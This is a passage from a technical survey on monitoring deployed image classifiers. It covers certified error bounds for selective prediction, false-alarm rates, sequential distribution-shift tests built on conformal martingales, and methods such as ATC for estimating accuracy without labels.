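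Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer thresholds by using a binary search, which moves to a more lenient threshold when the bound meets the target and to a stricter one when it doesn't. With 5,000 reference images, the search examines only 13 thresholds, so they divide d by 13. A weak point in their proof is that it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed beforehand, although the search picks each one according to the errors it has already counted. Even so, for all 38 thresholds they reported for CNNs on three image collections, the error rate on fresh images was within the computed bound.

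Those experiments also show how much the share of images a network can accept under a guarantee depends on the task. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a failure probability of only 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network could accept 79 percent of test images with a 1 percent error target. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 could accept only 49 percent with a 5 percent error target, even though the reference sample had about 25,000 images. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) still uses the procedure, well outside image classification, to identify molecules from mass spectra.

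*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that needs no correction for multiple testing. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, each at the full failure probability d, and stops at the first one that fails. The search can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most d.

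The search has to begin at a threshold that accepts enough images to test. A very strict threshold accepts so few that it fails for lack of data, which ends the search immediately. In their ImageNet experiment, which had a 15 percent target, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. For a 5 percent target with d = 0.05, the search would have to begin at a threshold that accepts at least 59 images.

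An operator can also split the labeled images, choose a threshold on one part and test only that threshold on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that this removes the need for a correction. Splitting leaves fewer images for the test, which matters when there are only a few hundred.

These methods all guarantee with high probability that the chosen threshold meets the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a different guarantee, that the chance of an accepted prediction being wrong stays below the target on average over possible reference samples. Some samples may then produce a threshold that is too lenient, as long as others offset them. An operator who will collect one reference sample and rely on it for a year would probably prefer the high-probability guarantee.

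### What a few hundred labels buy

Gogulapati ran the full procedure with reference samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. These are the results for entropy with a 5 percent target:

| Reference images | Accepted, with errors | Upper bound | Coverage on test images | Observed error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178, with 0 errors | 4.80% | 70.84% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401, with 4 errors | 4.22% | 80.56% | 1.30% |
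| 1,000 | 846, with 15 errors | 4.03% | 84.82% | 2.05% |

The classifier and the score are the same in every row, so the extra coverage comes entirely from more labels, which tighten the bound and allow a more lenient threshold. Going from 250 to 500 images raised the share of predictions the monitor accepted by about ten percentage points, and the next 500 images added about four. MSP gave nearly the same coverage, with 70.79, 80.36 and 84.80 percent at 250, 500 and 1,000 images.

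The observed error rates are far below 5 percent because the bounds are cautious. Without the correction for 315 rules, 15 errors among 846 images would have given a bound of about 2.7 percent instead of 4.03. The spacing of the candidate thresholds also matters, since the monitor cannot use a value between two of them. Gogulapati suggests that a smaller set of rules or a sequential test could raise coverage, but did not try either.

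Weak scores perform especially poorly when the sample is small. Gogulapati also tested an activation monitor, which measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class, and a score that combined this distance with MSP and entropy. Neither could certify the 5 percent target with 250 images. With so few labels, a rule can meet the target only if there are almost no errors among the images it ranks as most reliable, and these two scores placed more errors there. The 5,000 test images that the combined score ranked as most reliable included 34 errors, compared with 8 for entropy.

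These results come from one training run of one network on one collection of images. The reference sample contained only 81 errors. The two smaller samples were subsets of the largest, so the three rows are not independent repetitions. Gogulapati tested no shifted images. The results are good evidence of how the number of labels affects the procedure, but another classifier could have quite different coverage.

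### How many alarms are real

A threshold can meet its target and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If its monitor catches 80 percent of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the correct predictions, it will flag 80 errors and 990 correct predictions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
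| Correct predictions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises 1,070 alarms, of which only 80, about one in 13, are real, and it misses 20 errors. Correct predictions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even with a high detection rate, a modest false-alarm rate makes most alarms false.

Coverage is 89 percent, and selective risk is 0.22 percent, less than a quarter of the original error rate. The 1,070 images sent for review include 80 errors, compared with about 11 if the same number had been chosen at random. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in twelve out of thirteen alarms may start approving them without looking carefully. The calculation assumes that the reviewer corrects every error.

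Gogulapati's monitor had detection and false-alarm rates similar to those in the example. With the threshold certified on 1,000 images, the entropy monitor sent 1,518 test images to a person. These included 534 of the 708 errors (75 percent) and 10.6 percent of the correct predictions. A larger share of its alarms was real than in the example, 35 percent, because the classifier was wrong seven times as often. If developers improve a classifier and the monitor's two rates stay the same, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

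AUROC does not show this problem because it compares errors with correct predictions regardless of how many there are of each. To plan staff time, an operator needs the expected number of alarms and the share that will flag actual errors.

*Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, 2022) measured the same trade-off on German traffic signs, using a small CNN with 90.48 percent accuracy. Rejecting every prediction with an MSP below 0.8 removed 14.81 percent of the images, nearly half of which the CNN had misclassified, and caught 75.95 percent of the errors.

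Scholz and colleagues object that such a threshold can never catch an error whose MSP is above it, and that these errors are the most dangerous. They trained a second network to recognize images on which the first was likely to do badly. It caught some of the confident errors, but it had to reject 44.69 percent of the images to catch 77.87 percent of all errors. The simple threshold caught only two percentage points less while rejecting a third as many images. The predictions the second network accepted were wrong 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the simple threshold. The second network would be worth using only if confident errors do much more harm than others.

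### When the guarantee lapses

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that the reference images and the images met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. The same error rate b then applies to both, so the operator can use the reference images to learn about future ones. Under distribution shift, the bound is still valid for the distribution that produced the reference images but provides no guarantee for the new images.

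Selective risk can exceed the certified limit even if the monitor detects errors as well as before. Gogulapati's entropy threshold accepted about 25 percent of the errors and 89 percent of the correct predictions. If both shares stayed the same but the classifier's error rate tripled from 7 to 21 percent, selective risk would rise from 2.05 to about 6.8 percent, above the certified limit of 5 percent.

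*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports a similar result for networks that detect cars in laser scans of a road. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among accepted ones below 10 percent. On separate clear-weather scans the share was 9 percent, but in rain it was 17 percent. The AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks errors, was slightly higher in rain (0.856 compared with 0.844), so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Wrong detections had become more common, and they were spread differently over the scans. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not fully explain the increase.

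A monitor may reject more predictions after the images shift, yet the ones it accepts may still be less accurate than before. Weiss and Tonella tested entropy on ImageNet classifiers with the threshold set for 10 percent false alarms on ordinary images. On those images, the monitor accepted 80 percent of predictions, and 83 percent of the accepted ones were correct. On artificially corrupted images, it accepted only 55 percent, which would have more than doubled the number of images people had to check, yet only 73 percent of the accepted predictions were correct. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) likewise found that rejection became less effective at isolating the easy images as corruption grew.

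Collecting more reference images from the old conditions reduces the error from a small sample but not the error from shift, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats as a separate term. Patel and Jung instead retest the threshold on labeled data from each new condition. Their test can show that the limit holds, show that it doesn't, or be inconclusive. They connect this test to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that requires developers to evaluate conditions that could trigger hazardous behavior.

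Images may not be independent even when conditions stay the same. Video frames taken half a second apart show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 frames from a few recordings contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated images. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, their test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases. When they counted whole recordings instead, it was conclusive in only 5. One of their collections had 68 recordings for choosing a threshold. Even with no errors, 68 independent recordings cannot certify an error rate below 4.3 percent at d = 0.05, and certifying a rate of 1 percent would take 299 recordings. For an inspection camera, a few images from each of many production days would therefore make a better reference sample than thousands from one afternoon.

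## Watching a stream of predictions for change

A certified threshold is valid only while new images come from the same source as the reference sample, so the operator needs to notice when the source changes. A change such as a slowly fogging lens is detected from many entropies together, so the operator compares recent entropies with those of a reference sample. The sample needs no labels for this comparison, so a busy camera can supply thousands of values in a day.

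### Comparing a window with the reference sample

The simplest approach is to wait for a window of, say, 100 new predictions and apply a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of images below each entropy value in the two sets and takes the largest difference as its statistic. Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 reference images have an entropy below 0.3 nats, but only 62 percent of the latest 100 do, and the difference is smaller at every other value. The statistic is then 0.18. Without any change, samples of these sizes give a statistic above 0.14 about 5 percent of the time, so an operator who accepts that risk of a false alarm would raise an alarm.

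Comparing averages is even simpler, but it can miss changes. If half the images become easier for the network and the other half harder, the average may stay the same. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, by Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, tracked MSP in batches of 100 ImageNet predictions. New classes made up 1 percent of the first 2,000 images and between 2 and 25 percent of the next 2,000. Tracking the mean MSP was significantly worse at detecting the increase than methods that compared more of the distribution's shape.

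Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made an early, broad comparison of such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in many ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing one class. They then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separately to each of a ResNet-18's ten softmax probabilities. Using the Bonferroni correction for ten tests, they counted a shift as detected if at least one p-value was below 0.005. The table shows how often they detected a shift with different numbers of new images.

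| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only, all shifts | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax probabilities, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Softmax probabilities, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

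The softmax probabilities were more useful for detecting shifts than the images themselves, which supports monitoring a network from its outputs alone. Small shifts remained hard to detect even with 10,000 images. The tests also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where some of the sixes lean differently, but this did not harm the classifier.

An entropy monitor runs one test instead of ten, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. But entropy doesn't depend on which class gets which probability, so the monitor can miss label shift. A second test on the counts of predicted classes would cover this case.

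### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A two-sample test limits the risk of a false alarm (an alarm when the stream hasn't changed) for a single comparison. An operator who watches a stream makes many comparisons, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time.

If the operator tests each separate window of 100 images at the 5 percent level, using a reference sample so large that its sampling error is negligible, the chance of getting through k windows without a false alarm is 0.95 to the power k. After 14 windows a false alarm is more likely than not, and after 100 windows, or 10,000 images, its probability is 99.4 percent. Testing the latest 100 images after every new image raises this probability, because it includes all the tests on separate windows and adds others between them that can also give false alarms.

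A stricter significance level only delays false alarms. At 0.1 percent per window, at least one false alarm is more likely than not after 693 windows. The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which an operator usually doesn't, because the monitor runs for as long as the classifier does.

### Betting against "no change"

Testing by betting controls the risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. A hypothetical gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each image's entropy before the image arrives. As long as nothing has changed, every bet is fair, meaning that it leaves the gambler's wealth the same on average. The gambler can't go into debt. A gambler who becomes rich has either been very lucky or found a real change, so the wealth measures the evidence for a change.

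Mathematicians call a process that is fair in this way a martingale. If M_t is the wealth after image t, Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If no change occurs, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5 percent. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than 5 percent of the time, the average final wealth would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which fair bets cannot produce. The 5 percent limit covers all checks combined, so the operator may check after every image. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for this purpose. Its example allows a lifetime false-alarm risk of 0.1 percent, which means raising an alarm at a wealth of 1,000.

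The standard version is the conformal test martingale, which *Retrain or not retrain* recommends as a signal that a prediction algorithm needs retraining. It ranks each new entropy among all the earlier ones, including the reference sample, and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. This p is roughly the share of earlier entropies below the new one, with ties broken at random. Without a change, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier values were. A simple bet multiplies wealth by

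1 + η(p − 0.5)

where the gambler chooses η before seeing the image. Since p averages 0.5 without a change, the factor averages 1. With η = 1, an image with p = 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.4, and nine such images in a row would take it past 20. An image with p = 0.1 would multiply it by 0.6.

### How the reference sample becomes contaminated

The standard method adds every new image to the reference sample, so images that arrive after a change gradually come to look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with simulated scores in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They drew 100 reference scores and 300 further scores from a normal distribution, then shifted the distribution upward by one standard deviation. A shifted score exceeds an ordinary one 76 percent of the time, so p at first averages 0.76. Once 400 shifted scores have joined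 the 400 ordinary ones, the average falls to 0.63, and after 2,000 it is 0.54, so a test that hasn't detected the change by then may never detect it.

Starting without a reference sample makes detection worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated a sudden change in class frequencies and found that wealth did not grow at all when the change was present from the first image, because there were no normal images to compare with. When the change came a little later, only a small fraction of the 50 runs detected it, even though the change reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent.

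Fixing the reference sample, the obvious remedy, means the values of p are no longer independent, because the gambler compares every new image with the same reference images. If those images were unusually easy, almost every new image would rank high, and a gambler who noticed this could profit even if the stream had not changed. Shaer and colleagues found that fixing the sample and betting as before raised the false alarm rate above the 5 percent limit, even with large reference samples.

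Their own solution deducts a charge from every bet. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any given value differs from the true share by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the size of the reference sample. The charge is proportional to ε, so the gambler profits in the long run only if the average p is more than ε away from 0.5. For δ = 0.05, ε is 0.06 with 500 reference images but 0.30 with 20. In the second case, p would have to average more than 0.80 or less than 0.20. When Shaer and colleagues tested the method on the softmax entropies of a vision transformer, using corrupted ImageNet photographs, it beat the standard martingale once the reference sample had about 500 images.

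### Predicting the next rank exactly

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid this charge by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The n reference entropies divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and a new image has rank j if its entropy falls in the jth gap from the bottom. Before the first image, every gap is equally likely. Each image that lands in a gap is evidence that the gap covers a common range of entropies, which makes it a likelier place for the next one. If N_j of the t − 1 earlier images landed in gap j, the probability that image t does so is

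π_j = (1 + N_j) / (n + t)

This holds for any distribution of entropies, provided that the entropies of all the images, including the reference images, are drawn from it independently. The ranks behave like draws from an urn that starts with one ball for each gap. After each draw, the ball is returned along with another of the same kind.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Set wealth M to 1 and the bet λ to 0.
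2. For each new image, calculate the probabilities π_j from the earlier ranks.
3. Find the image's rank R among the fixed reference entropies, breaking ties at random.
4. Give the rank a value h((R − 1)/n), where h is a function chosen in advance. Subtract the average value that the probabilities π_j predict. The result is the payoff Z.
5. Multiply M by 1 + λZ, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.
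6. Adjust λ in the direction that would have earned more. With g = Z/(1 + λZ), add 4.5g to λ after dividing it by one plus the sum of all g² so far. Then limit λ so that no single image can reduce wealth by more than three quarters.

The subtraction in step 4 makes the bet fair, meaning that its payoff Z averages zero when there is no change. The factor 1 + λZ therefore averages 1 for any λ chosen beforehand.

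Consider n = 4 reference images and the function h(u) = u − 1/2, which Kuang and Xia call the order feature. The five possible ranks have values −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The first image has a higher entropy than all four reference images, so its rank is 5. All ranks were equally likely, so the predicted average was 0 and the payoff is 0.5. Wealth stays at 1 because λ was still 0. Step 6 then calculates a new λ of 4.5 × 0.5/1.25 = 1.8, which the limit reduces to 1.

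For the second image, the top rank has a probability of 2/6 and the others 1/6 each. The predicted average is now 0.083.

| Rank of second image | Probability | Value | Payoff | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1/6 | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.42 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 1. If the second image also has the top rank, wealth goes from 1 to 1.42. Wealth would pass 20 only after an unbroken run of 19 images with the top rank, because each top rank is less surprising than the last. By the 19th, the formula gives the top rank a probability of 19/23. With only four reference images, a long run of high entropies could mean that those four were easy.

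Random tie-breaking matters when a service rounds its probabilities, because many confident predictions then have an entropy of exactly zero. Kuang and Xia simulated an extreme case in which the score had only two possible values and the stream did not change. Their test raised a false alarm in 3.4 percent of 5,000 runs, while the published code for Shaer and colleagues' method raised one in every run.

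### Falling entropy is also a change

Although high entropy is associated with errors, entropy can also fall when something goes wrong, so an operator who watches only for a rise can miss a failure. For example, a blocked lens may produce blank images that the network confidently assigns to one class, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was confident about random noise. A fall is particularly dangerous in a system that sends high-entropy images to a person, because the person will see fewer images just when the classifier has become less reliable.

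Some betting rules detect changes in only one direction. In one simulation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) multiply wealth by 0.15 × p^(−0.85). This gives a factor of 7.5 when p is 0.01 but only 0.16 when p is 0.9. If the operator defines p so that high entropies give small values, a run of unusually low entropies quickly drives wealth towards zero and no alarm follows. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a guide to the Python library MAPIE, warns that one of the library's tests reacts mainly to one-sided departures.

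The order feature works in both directions because λ can become negative. In the example with four reference images, two bottom ranks in a row would also have raised wealth to 1.42. What it misses is a change that pushes some entropies up and others down, leaving the average rank in the middle. For this, Kuang and Xia use a second function, the dispersion feature:

h(u) = |2u − 1| − 1/2

The dispersion feature gives high values to both ends of the ranking and low values to the middle. Simulations with 1,000 reference scores increased the standard deviation of a normally distributed score by half without moving its center. After 1,000 new scores, the dispersion feature had detected nearly all of these changes, while the order feature, the standard martingale and Shaer and colleagues' method had detected almost none.

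An operator who doesn't know what to expect can split the initial wealth equally between the two features and watch the total, which is still fair. At worst, the total is half what the better feature would have earned alone, and if there is a real change, further winnings soon make up the difference.

### A test on corrupted photographs

Kuang and Xia tested these methods on the softmax entropy of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The reference sample contained 20, 30 or 50 clean images, and the stream contained 5,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used all 15 types of corruption at the highest of five severities and ran ten trials per type, each with a random selection of images. They set α to 0.05. The table shows how many corrupted images it took to raise an alarm in 80 percent of the 150 trials.

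| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order feature | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Order and dispersion, half each | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard martingale, growing sample | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Shaer and colleagues, fixed sample with a charge | Not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The charge explains the last row. Because of it, the average p must be at least 0.30 away from 0.5 with 20 reference images, 0.25 with 30 and 0.19 with 50, and some corruptions evidently did not change the entropies enough to meet this requirement. The difference between the methods is much smaller with larger reference samples. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the order feature needed 10 to 23 percent fewer new scores than Shaer and colleagues' method.

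The advantage over the standard martingale is harder to interpret. The evidence still fades with a fixed reference sample, because the predicted probabilities adapt to the changed images. The average payoff shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), almost exactly the rate at which contamination reduces the standard method's average gain. With 20 reference images, it is below half its initial value by the 28th new image. But Kuang and Xia limited the standard method to bets of η = 0.5, so one image could raise its wealth by at most 25 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the order feature. The order feature's larger bets may account for part of the gap.

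Kuang and Xia also ran the experiment at severities 1 to 4 and plotted the detection curves. According to their theory, if a change moves the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a distance Δ from 0.5, the number of images needed to detect it is roughly proportional to 1/Δ². A milder change that moves the average half as far should therefore take at least four times as many images to detect, and guaranteeing detection also requires about four times as many reference images. Shaer and colleagues saw the same tendency on ImageNet photographs. Digital artifacts altered the entropies only slightly and took longer to detect than blur and weather effects.

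Every stream in these experiments was a random selection of separate photographs. A bet that is fair on such images may not be fair on consecutive video frames, where one difficult scene can produce a hundred high entropies in a row. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem open. A reference sample that covers only daytime will also cause an alarm at nightfall, but that alarm is correct.

### A limit on what any test can detect

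Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor can run indefinitely without detecting a slight change if the change is present from the first monitored image and the reference sample is small.

The argument compares two situations. In the first, the reference images are normal and the stream has changed. In the second, the reference images already come from the changed distribution, so the stream matches them and an alarm would be false. Only the reference images differ between the two situations, so even a very long stream provides no further information about what normal images were like. A test that must work for any distribution therefore cannot distinguish the two situations better than the best possible test on the reference images alone.

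For a normally distributed score whose average shifts by μ standard deviations, the chance of ever detecting the change is at most

Φ(√n × μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For μ = 0.5, n = 20 and α = 0.05, this is Φ(2.24 − 1.64), or about 72 percent. The table gives the limit for other cases, again with α = 0.05.

| Reference images | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
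|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 55% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and an actual test may do considerably worse. In practice the limits are easy to raise by collecting more reference images, because reference entropies need no labels. An operator with a few thousand normal images is limited mainly by how quickly evidence of a change accumulates. The limit also rises if the change comes later, because normal images at the start of the stream help in the same way as additional reference images.

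The 5 percent limit on false alarms in Kuang and Xia's test is an average over possible reference samples, so the risk can be higher for an unlucky sample. They prove that a test that kept the risk at 5 percent for practically every reference sample, whatever the distribution, would have at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any change. Shaer and colleagues avoid this by letting their guarantee fail for a share δ of samples. With δ = 0.1 and a limit of α = 0.05 for the remaining samples, as in their simulations, the overall false-alarm risk could be as high as 14.5 percent.

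### Changes that come late

Most classifiers work normally for some time before anything changes, which makes betting tests slower to detect the change. Until then, betting has no expected gain, so a good strategy shrinks its bets toward zero. Its adjustments to the bets also get smaller. In Kuang and Xia's test, the sum that divides each adjustment is around 330 after 4,000 normal images, so even a top rank moves λ by less than 0.01. When they shifted a simulated score by two standard deviations, the order feature took 11 images to reach 80 percent detection if the shift came immediately, and 113 if it came after 4,000 normal images.

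*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until their starting time, then bets without using any earlier images. The gambler who starts just after the change has therefore lost no money and has no strategy to unlearn. The combined bet is still fair because the shares add up to 1.

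Gamblers who start late receive very small shares of the wealth. The one who starts at the first image gets 37 percent, and the one who starts at image 4,001 gets about 2.5 millionths. That smaller stake would have to double about 23 times to reach 20 on its own, compared with 6 times for the first gambler's stake. Wealth grows exponentially once the bets are right, so the extra doublings take only a few dozen images.

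Their simulations confirm this. With 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay rose from 22 images when the shift was immediate to 54 when it came after 4,000 normal images. For Shaer and colleagues' method, it rose from 24 to 216. On the entropies of a vision transformer, with 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs before the corrupted ones, the two methods had median delays of 51 and 245 images, respectively.

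Liu, Prinster and Orabona's method still uses Shaer and colleagues' charge, so it also needs a reasonably large reference sample. It is probably the better choice for a monitor that will run for months and has hundreds of reference images or more, while Kuang and Xia's test suits one that must start with a few dozen. The two methods could be combined, since a gambler who bets on Kuang and Xia's ranks can also keep money in cash instead of betting it, but neither paper tests this combination.

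Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that if the lifetime risk of a false alarm has a fixed limit, the delay in detecting a change must grow at least logarithmically with the time before it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of the standard martingale can grow linearly with that time, and that restarting the bets reduces this growth to logarithmic.

An operator who accepts occasional false alarms can avoid a detection delay that grows with the monitor's age. Instead of limiting the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, the operator sets a minimum for the average number of images before the first one, such as 10,000. A false alarm is then certain to occur eventually. In Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's version, the chance of one within the first 500 images would be at most 500/10,000, or 5 percent. This suits an inspection camera that a technician can check in ten minutes. If every alarm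 stops a production line or withdraws a medical tool from use, limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm is probably worth the longer delay.

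## Estimating accuracy without labels after a change

An alarm from a sequential test shows that the entropies have changed, but not whether the classifier has become less accurate. Suppose a camera's classifier is right 92 percent of the time, and then fog on the lens raises average entropy from 0.30 to 0.45 nats. The fog may blur every image slightly, which flattens the probabilities without changing which class is most probable, so accuracy stays at 92 percent. Or it may spoil only 15 percent of the images and raise the entropy of each by 1 nat, which increases the average by the same amount. If accuracy on those images falls from 92 to 32 percent, overall accuracy drops to 83 percent.

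Several methods try to estimate the new accuracy from the unlabeled images. They compare the classifier's outputs on these images with its outputs on a labeled reference sample from before the change.

### Three estimates from the same outputs

**Mean confidence** is the average MSP of the new images. It equals the accuracy if the classifier is well calibrated on those images, but calibration on the old data often does not carry over, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the average usually overstates accuracy.

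**Difference of confidences (DoC)** subtracts the overconfidence measured on the reference sample:

estimated accuracy = mean MSP (new) − [mean MSP (reference) − accuracy (reference)]

If a classifier has a mean maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 95 percent and an accuracy of 92 percent on the reference images, it is overconfident by three points. If its mean MSP on new images is 88 percent, difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts those three points and estimates an accuracy of 85 percent. The estimate is right only if the classifier is still overconfident by three points after the change. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a fuller version that learns the correction from many samples altered to resemble the expected shift.

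**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** counts images instead of averaging their scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed it with two scores, MSP and negative entropy, which is entropy with its sign reversed so that higher values mean more reliable predictions. The procedure is short:

1. Measure accuracy on the reference sample, for example 92 percent of 1,000 images.
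2. Find the threshold that 92 percent of the reference images exceed. This might be −0.62, so that 920 images have an entropy below 0.62 nats.
3. Count how many new images exceed the same threshold. If 4,000 of 5,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 80 percent.

ATC's estimate can be correct even if some images above the threshold are misclassified, as long as an equal number below it are classified correctly. The two numbers are always equal on the reference sample, because the threshold is set so that 920 images lie above it and the classifier got 920 right in total. If 45 of the images above the threshold are errors, 45 of those below it must be correct. The numbers may differ for the new images. If 400 of the 4,000 new images above the threshold were errors and only 250 of the 1,000 below it were correct, the true accuracy would be 77 percent, while ATC would estimate 80 percent.

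Since ATC only counts images on each side of a threshold, the probabilities do not have to be well calibrated. With two classes, MSP and negative entropy rank images identically, so they give the same ATC estimate.

### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues tested the methods on DenseNet-121, a CNN, after temperature scaling on the reference sample. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

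| New images | Mean confidence | DoC | ATC with MSP | ATC with negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 10.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, from other sources | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

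ATC was clearly better than the two averages everywhere, and neither of its scores was consistently better than the other. All the methods did badly on new subtypes in Living-17, a set of 17 broad classes of living things. A new subtype might be a breed of dog missing from the training images. In a separate comparison on new subtypes, learning a correction from labeled shifts of the familiar subtypes cut DoC's error from 24 to 13 points, but ATC's error was only 10 points without one.

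ATC also did better in a newer test. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) applied ResNets to 197 shifted image sets, made up of corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and skin-lesion photographs from seven other collections. The CIFAR networks were trained on deliberately unbalanced data, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. ATC was off by 4.4 points on average and DoC by 10.4. Mean confidence was off by 7.3, even with a temperature chosen to make it match accuracy on the reference sample.

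Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore gave each predicted class its own threshold, which reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points. Adding a temperature for each class reduced it to 2.9. When class frequencies changed so that the new images came only from the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, separate settings for each class reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

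An estimate with an average error of about four points is accurate enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 92 to 70 percent, but not to distinguish 92 from 90. That error is averaged over many shifts, and the error on the one shift an operator faces may be much larger.

Other recent methods use additional information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies a threshold like ATC's to the combined predictions of two models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also uses how widely the predictions are spread over the classes. Zang and colleagues estimate the error rate from the distance between the detector's probabilities on new radar echoes and the class frequencies in the training data. Their method beat the label-free alternatives they tested on recorded radar data. However, if targets became more common, even a perfect detector's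 outputs would move away from the training frequencies, and the method would overestimate the error rate.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose a factory uses a camera and a classifier to inspect parts, and it changes suppliers. Thirty percent of the new parts have a dark mark, and the classifier classifies all of these as sound. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent if the mark is dye and these parts are sound, but 50 percent if the mark is corrosion and they are all defective. The images, probabilities and entropies are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate. An estimate of 80 percent would be 30 points too high if the mark is corrosion, and an estimate of 65 percent would be off by 15 points in either case.

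Collecting more images does not remove the need for assumptions about the change. Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the exact distributions of the labeled reference data and the new images could not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images without such assumptions. The assumptions must leave only one possible P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image. Someone who knew P(Y | X) could also build the best possible classifier for the new images, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task.

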